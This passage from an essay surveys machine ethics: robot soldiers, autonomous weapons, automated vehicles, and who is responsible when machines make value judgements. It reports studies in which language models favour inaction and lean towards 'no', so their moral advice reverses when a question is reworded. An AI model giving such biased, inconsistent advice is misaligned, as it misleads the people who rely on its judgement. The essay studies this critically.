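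A machine might be capable of moral invention even if Doat is right, as he may well be, that nobody can write down how it works. AI systems have now proved long-open mathematical conjectures, and their developers didn't need a theory of mathematical invention because they trained the systems instead of programming each step. The comparison with mathematics therefore weakens Doat's argument. One important difference still favours him, because no procedure could confirm that a new moral norm is an improvement in the way a computer can check a proof line by line. If a machine produced such a norm, people would still have to argue about whether to accept it.

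### Robots that behave better than soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robot soldiers would be more ethical than human ones because they would stay calm in any circumstances and obey the laws of war. His argument doesn't depend on whether machines deliberate. In his design, as Bonnemains and colleagues describe it, those laws constrain what the robot may do. A module called the Ethical Adaptor can tighten the constraints based on results, but it can't relax them.

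The ONERA team find the phrase "more ethical" questionable because it suggests that all ethical considerations can be ordered on a single scale, which is hardly possible in real situations. This is a fair objection to ranking robots above soldiers in general, but Arkin doesn't need a general ranking. If robots killed fewer civilians and did no worse in any other respect, they would be better than soldiers even without a single scale. The team's own utilitarian framework works this way, since it prefers a decision only when both its benefits and its harms compare well. But robots might do worse in other respects. For example, a robot that never shoots in anger may also fail to see that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender.

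Ganascia and colleagues examine Arkin's claim that the robots would obey the law. To obey it, a robot would have to apply the principle of discrimination, which requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the principle of proportionality. They see no obvious way to derive concrete, objective criteria from either principle. Target recognition software, as they described it in 2018, matches signals against stored signatures of large objects such as tanks and radars, but it can't assess whether there are civilians nearby. In some wars the fighters wear no uniform. Ganascia and colleagues argue that if people can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, it is illusory to expect a machine to learn the difference from the same photographs.

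The argument from photographs is weaker than it looks. Programs sometimes find patterns that people miss, and the labels for training them needn't come from the pictures, because investigators may establish later who was fighting. A more serious obstacle is proportionality, which in the law of armed conflict requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate. Investigators can't establish later how much harm a given advantage justifies.

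Tessier says this in the same year she published a formal model with a proportionality rule. The two papers are compatible because a person still has to tell the model which harm is proportionate to which benefit. In both papers, a machine can process judgements of proportionality, but neither paper offers a way for it to make them.

Ganascia and colleagues also expect these difficulties to delay fully autonomous weapons, perhaps indefinitely. This conclusion is much less secure, because it assumes that armies will wait until a weapon can assess its own compliance with the law, and an army in a hurry might deploy one sooner.

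### Language models

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text and then adjust it, partly using human ratings, rather than writing into it an order of preference between lives and goods. In *Usages en recherche de logiciels (dits d'« intelligence artificielle ») de production de texte* (2025), slides for a congress of English scholars, Tessier describes the result as a mixture of statistical correlations, filtering and human annotation. Because it is software, it does not "understand" and has no notion of "truth", and its "dialogue" is an illusion. The summary of the 2026 talk adds that the same question can get different answers, and that fluent writing can create an illusion of comprehension, particularly for non-experts.

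Her points about research integrity and everyday use don't quite settle the question about ethics. Being software doesn't show that a system can't understand, unless one has already decided that software never does. A statistical training method also doesn't tell us everything about what the trained system can do. In the case of the diabetic patient and the chocolate, a current model can set out what is at stake, ask what the patient agreed to, and change its advice when told that he has had two emergencies this month. From the outside, this looks a good deal like case-by-case deliberation. It also weakens the 2018 objection about universal rules, because the model can respond to the details without first stating a general law. The worry that a system could learn human misconduct remains.

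The companies that build these models do not share Tessier's reluctance. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. When the company reorganised it in October 2026, it argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement where their instructions give no answer. On Tessier's definition, the people who argue over such a text and revise it are engaged in ethics. But both companies want the model itself to exercise judgement in situations the text doesn't cover, which she reserves for people. She does not appear to have commented publicly on either document, or on the two studies that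 follow.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with answers from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column by a professional philosopher. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. If all that matters is whether a human observer would consider the reasoning ethical, language models had arguably reached the 2018 paper's goal by then, without a formal model of any ethical framework. Tessier would presumably reply that the participants were rating the quality of the prose. The study can't rule that out, because it measured what people thought of the advice, not how the model produced it.

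Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, give her some support. They put 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set consequences against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study with 474 participants, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The participants didn't show this bias. A model whose advice reverses when "Should I do it?" becomes "Should I refrain?" is not weighing the values at stake, however thoughtful its explanation sounds.

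The models in that study date from 2024, and later ones may be more consistent. The biases probably came from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The researchers could infer even this only by comparing models with and without fine-tuning. The labels in the drone model are much easier to inspect.

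## Who is responsible, and what is risked by delegating value judgements

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to ETHICAA's white paper, published four months later, the car's sensors detected her, but the software treated her as a harmless obstacle, like a plastic bag or dead leaves. Uber had set the software to ignore such obstacles because reacting to them made the ride jerky. US accident investigators later described a different fault, in which the software kept reclassifying her and never recognised her as a pedestrian, but on either account the car was not solving a trolley problem.

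Several human choices contributed to the car's failure to brake. Engineers selected and calibrated the sensors. People also decided which kinds of object the software would recognise, how much needless braking passengers should tolerate, and whether to test on public roads with one safety driver. Only the safety driver faced criminal charges. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

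In *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2018 article for CNRS News, Tessier and the roboticist Raja Chatila asked about the same chain of choices in weapons. They asked who would describe and model the targets, who would choose the information used in the computation, and who would specify the algorithms. They also asked how anyone would establish that the algorithms comply with international agreements, especially if they can learn, and who should answer for a violation. They said designers should make learning systems able to explain their reasoning to human operators, who "remain responsible for their implementation". This puts responsibility on the operators at the end of the chain, although most of the questions are about people earlier in it.

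Tracing the chain doesn't settle who is to blame, either. ETHICAA gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who agree to throw stones at a bottle. Suzy throws first and breaks it. Under a common test of causation, she caused the break only if the bottle would have survived had she not thrown. It wouldn't have, because Billy would have hit it, so by this test Suzy didn't cause the break, which is absurd. An engineer who set a bad threshold could likewise argue that a colleague's mistake would have caused the crash anyway.

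### Shared authority

In 2012, Gros and colleagues proposed that armed robots and their operators should share authority, with either able to take over from the other. For instance, the robot could return to base when the operator has overlooked that it is low on fuel, or take control when it detects that the operator is exhausted or has stopped noticing things.

Responsibility depends on who has authority. While the operator has it, the robot is a tool, and Gros and colleagues apply vicarious liability, under which a person is liable for what someone or something does on their behalf. In one place they assign this liability to the nearest person in the chain of command who authorised the deployment, and in another to the operator, who may be a different person.

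They suggest a "contract", based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement, for the periods when the robot has authority. Whichever party breaks a clause is morally responsible for the resulting accident, and a party that sees the other about to cause an accident and does nothing shares the responsibility. A human offender goes before the courts, while a robot receives "treatment", meaning that engineers replace the faulty part of its program or hardware.

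Gros and colleagues propose this only tentatively, and it doesn't fit well with the rest of their paper. They define moral responsibility as belonging to a conscious and willing agent who can state the purposes of its actions, and they say no robot yet meets these requirements. A contract can't make a robot meet them. It makes more sense as a technical specification of when control should be transferred. Replacing a component after an accident may prevent another, but it leaves the victims with nobody to hold accountable. In her later texts, Tessier moves away from the idea of a responsible robot.

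Gros and colleagues would give the operator authority in an ethical conflict, while the robot displays relevant information and acts as a "handrail" that keeps decisions within the laws of war. This is weak because a program has to determine what is relevant. An operator who sees a missile launcher on the screen, but not the families sheltering behind it, may decide freely and carefully and still be badly wrong. Chatila and Tessier recognise this problem, writing that the operator must always have sufficient and up-to-date information, and that someone must determine how the machine's selection influences human understanding and decisions.

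### How operators respond to a machine's judgement

Tessier had already helped to run an experiment on this. Collart, Gateau and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts*, asked 22 participants to supervise ten simulated drones surveying a city. Managing flight parameters and memorising instructions kept the participants busy. Then a drone was damaged, and they had to choose where it should crash. Only one of the two crashes involved a moral choice; the other was a control. The software had a default choice, which participants could confirm, change or leave to take effect. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and a sensor measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex.

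Only one participant left the choice to the drone. The researchers had expected distrust, but the eye tracker showed that 19 of the 22 participants never saw the default decision, so distrust of that decision can't explain their choices. Participants took 14.1 seconds on average in the moral case and 11.9 in the control case, but the difference was not significant. Oxygen levels changed, but the researchers couldn't rule out surprise or hand movements as the cause. They listed the decision window's poor design among the study's limits and planned a new version with 40 repetitions per condition. The experiment therefore reveals little about deference, though it does show that a poor display can cause operators with full authority to miss the machine's contribution.

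People who notice a machine's advice often follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people the footbridge dilemma and advice from an early version of ChatGPT. When the advice came with reasons, 70% of those advised to push the man judged pushing him right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. Attributing the advice to a "moral advisor" made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are distressing and that any advice offers an easy way to escape them.

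In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found that reasons did matter in an experiment with 165 participants and 18 dilemmas. Some participants heard six actors on a video call give unanimous answers. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, though a researcher was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual moral view. Participants conformed to the voice about as much as to the human majority when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and less when it didn't.

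These results are awkward for Chatila and Tessier, who rely on explanations to keep operators in charge. In one experiment, explanations did not change how far people followed the advice, and in the other they made people more willing to go along with answers that most would normally reject. Neither experiment tested trained operators with real responsibilities, who may be harder to sway, but an explanation can still persuade people without helping them to judge.

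### The responsibility gap

If operators are so easily led, it may be unfair to blame them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued more generally in 2004 that it is fair to hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns after leaving the factory may act in ways that nobody could have predicted, even in principle. Nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

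Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it does once it chooses for itself. The commanding officer didn't order the attack and couldn't foresee it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be accountable for the deaths and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

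Gros and colleagues reply that punishment is only one way to change behaviour, so a robot could be responsible even though it can't suffer. This partly misses Sparrow's point, since punishment also expresses blame, and replacing a component doesn't.

Bonnemains and colleagues come close to Matthias's premise in their formal model. They assume, for simplicity, that the agent is responsible for its own decisions, and add that an agent unable to predict a fact can hardly be responsible for it. The assumption is in tension with Tessier's public view that responsibility stays with people, but it can be read as a way of specifying in the program which consequences belong to which decision. However, if being unable to predict a fact excuses a program, it also seems to excuse a designer who couldn't foresee what the program would learn, which is Matthias's argument.

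Tessier's best answer is that people can foresee that a system will be unpredictable. A company that knowingly releases an unpredictable system can answer for that decision even if it couldn't foresee the particular accident. Chatila and Tessier apply this reasoning to swarms, which they want banned because machines that behave predictably alone may become unpredictable together. Sparrow could agree with this. The answer keeps systems that would create a responsibility gap out of use, but it is less help with those already in use, including language models whose developers can't predict their replies in detail.

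The ETHICAA consortium offers a second answer by separating responsibility from guilt. Being responsible means having to answer for one's acts and accept their consequences, including failures. A pupil who gets a sum wrong is responsible for the error but not guilty of anything, whereas a drunk driver who kills someone is both responsible and guilty. On this account, a maker or commander can owe an explanation and compensation without having meant any harm. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap, but it does not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone who could justly be punished for a war crime, not only someone who owes compensation.

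Neither answer makes it fair to hold the operator solely responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Saying that "operators remain responsible" could easily put them in this position unless designers and commanders remain responsible too.

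People may also blame the machine. In Malle's 2015 trolley experiment, participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. Bonnemains and colleagues cite the experiment when they argue that giving ethics to machines involves more than copying human norms. The experiment also suggests that telling the public that machines can't be responsible won't stop people from blaming them. It didn't address whether people then blame the manufacturer less.

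### The committee's opinion on automated vehicles

The French pilot committee for digital ethics, CNPEN, discussed these problems in relation to cars in *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021). The members present at its plenary session adopted this opinion unanimously. Tessier and Chatila were the rapporteurs of the working group, which had four other members, so Tessier had a leading part in the opinion, but it is the committee's and not hers alone.

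CNPEN objects even to the word "delegate". It argues that people delegate to other people, and transfer some responsibility along with the decision. Using the word for a car suggests that the machine could have the same moral or even legal standing as a human being. In their 2018 paper, Bonnemains and colleagues had quoted without objection a US definition of autonomy as the result of "delegation of a decision". French law also uses the term, in *délégation de conduite*.

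CNPEN lists options for unavoidable accidents without choosing between them. Authorities could keep automated vehicles out of some areas or restrict them to separate lanes. Designers could program explicit rules, which the law would set out, or write software that makes no special provision for dilemmas. They could also make the car's behaviour random. CNPEN says this would break the chain of causes leading to the harm and discourage people from seeing the car as a moral agent. The effect on how people see the car is plausible, but it is doubtful that randomness would break the causal chain, because someone still has to choose the random procedure and the options it covers.

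The opinion is better on remote operators, who may supervise several vehicles at once. During long quiet periods their attention may drift, and then several incidents may happen together. An operator who hasn't been following events may intervene wrongly. CNPEN wants remote operators of public or shared vehicles to be able to take over at any time, as far as feasible, but also wants procedures for when an operator fails to react. It rules out letting a vehicle learn while in use, because the vehicle's behaviour could become unpredictable.

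A legal annex describes how France has divided criminal liability for automated vehicles. Under an ordinance of April 2021, drivers are not liable while the automated system is on and working within its conditions of use, and the law presumes that the manufacturer is. Drivers become liable again if they take back control, fail to do so by the end of a transition period, or disobey the police. Remote operators are liable for offences they commit by intervening or failing to intervene. A legislature can therefore assign criminal liability even if philosophers have not resolved the responsibility gap. Compensation was less settled. According to the annex, the owner's insurer would probably pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, who might be the carmaker, a software supplier or the operator of the infrastructure.

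### What people gain and lose

Speed is one good reason to hand some value judgements to machines anyway. A driver with half a second before a collision can't deliberate, whereas designers can argue for months about what a car should do. On Tessier's own definition, this could put more ethics into the outcome, though the designers settle on a rule, which can't respond to a case they didn't imagine. But ETHICAA warns that formal ethical reasoning by machines takes far longer than a car or a high-frequency trading program can wait. It suggests computing a rough answer and improving it as time allows, or working out decisions beforehand.

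A second advantage is consistency, since a fixed program gives the same result on the same inputs and doesn't get tired. It can also show an operator arguments they had missed, as Bonnemains and colleagues hope. People seem fairly open to this limited role. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found a stronger preference for AI when it checked compliance with moral rules than when it made moral decisions. Checking compliance is close to the "handrail" role in the 2012 paper.

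Tessier's 2017 slides point out that, to choose its victims, a car might need data on its occupants, the people in other vehicles and nearby pedestrians, including their number, age and social position. She also asked whether people should be able to adjust the car's reactions, and how a company would advertise them. Whether the car needs such data depends on the rule it follows, however. A German ethics commission, whose report CNPEN summarises, ruled out any distinction between persons, and a car following this rule would not need data on anyone's age or status.

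Categories can also influence the people making the judgements. The Moral Machine, an MIT website, shows visitors accidents in which a driverless car must hit one group or another. It classifies the potential victims as young or old, athletic or obese, and law-abiding or not. Bonnemains and colleagues object that visitors' choices rest on an "obviously biased" categorisation. Visitors can ignore body weight, but its inclusion suggests that it might be a reason to let someone die.

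Relying on machines may also change the people who use them. On a slide about companion and assistance robots, Tessier asks whether users might submit to the robot, but doesn't develop the point. Her 2026 talk goes further, though it deals mainly with generative AI rather than robots. According to the two listeners who summarised it, she warned that people can lose skills and expertise when they save time, and that dependence and weaker critical thinking may follow. She wanted to preserve people's capacity to think, judge and act independently. The summary has no evidence of how large these effects are. But if they are real, they undermine shared authority, because an operator who has lost the habit of judging is a poor safeguard. She also expected companies to need fewer beginners, which raises the question of where experienced operators would come from.

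Similar worries lead ETHICAA to advise designers to make systems intelligible, so that users can take back control, for example by switching off location tracking. It also recommends keeping the ethical parts of a program separate from the rest, so that the ethical assumptions are easier to find and replace. Designers should also examine their own subjective choices and resist turning values into numbers, such as a weight of 0.6 for one ethical framework and 0.2 for another. It can make sense to count victims, but not to assign weights that have no objective basis. A designer asked to explain a decision based on such weights can only reply that the chosen option had the highest score.
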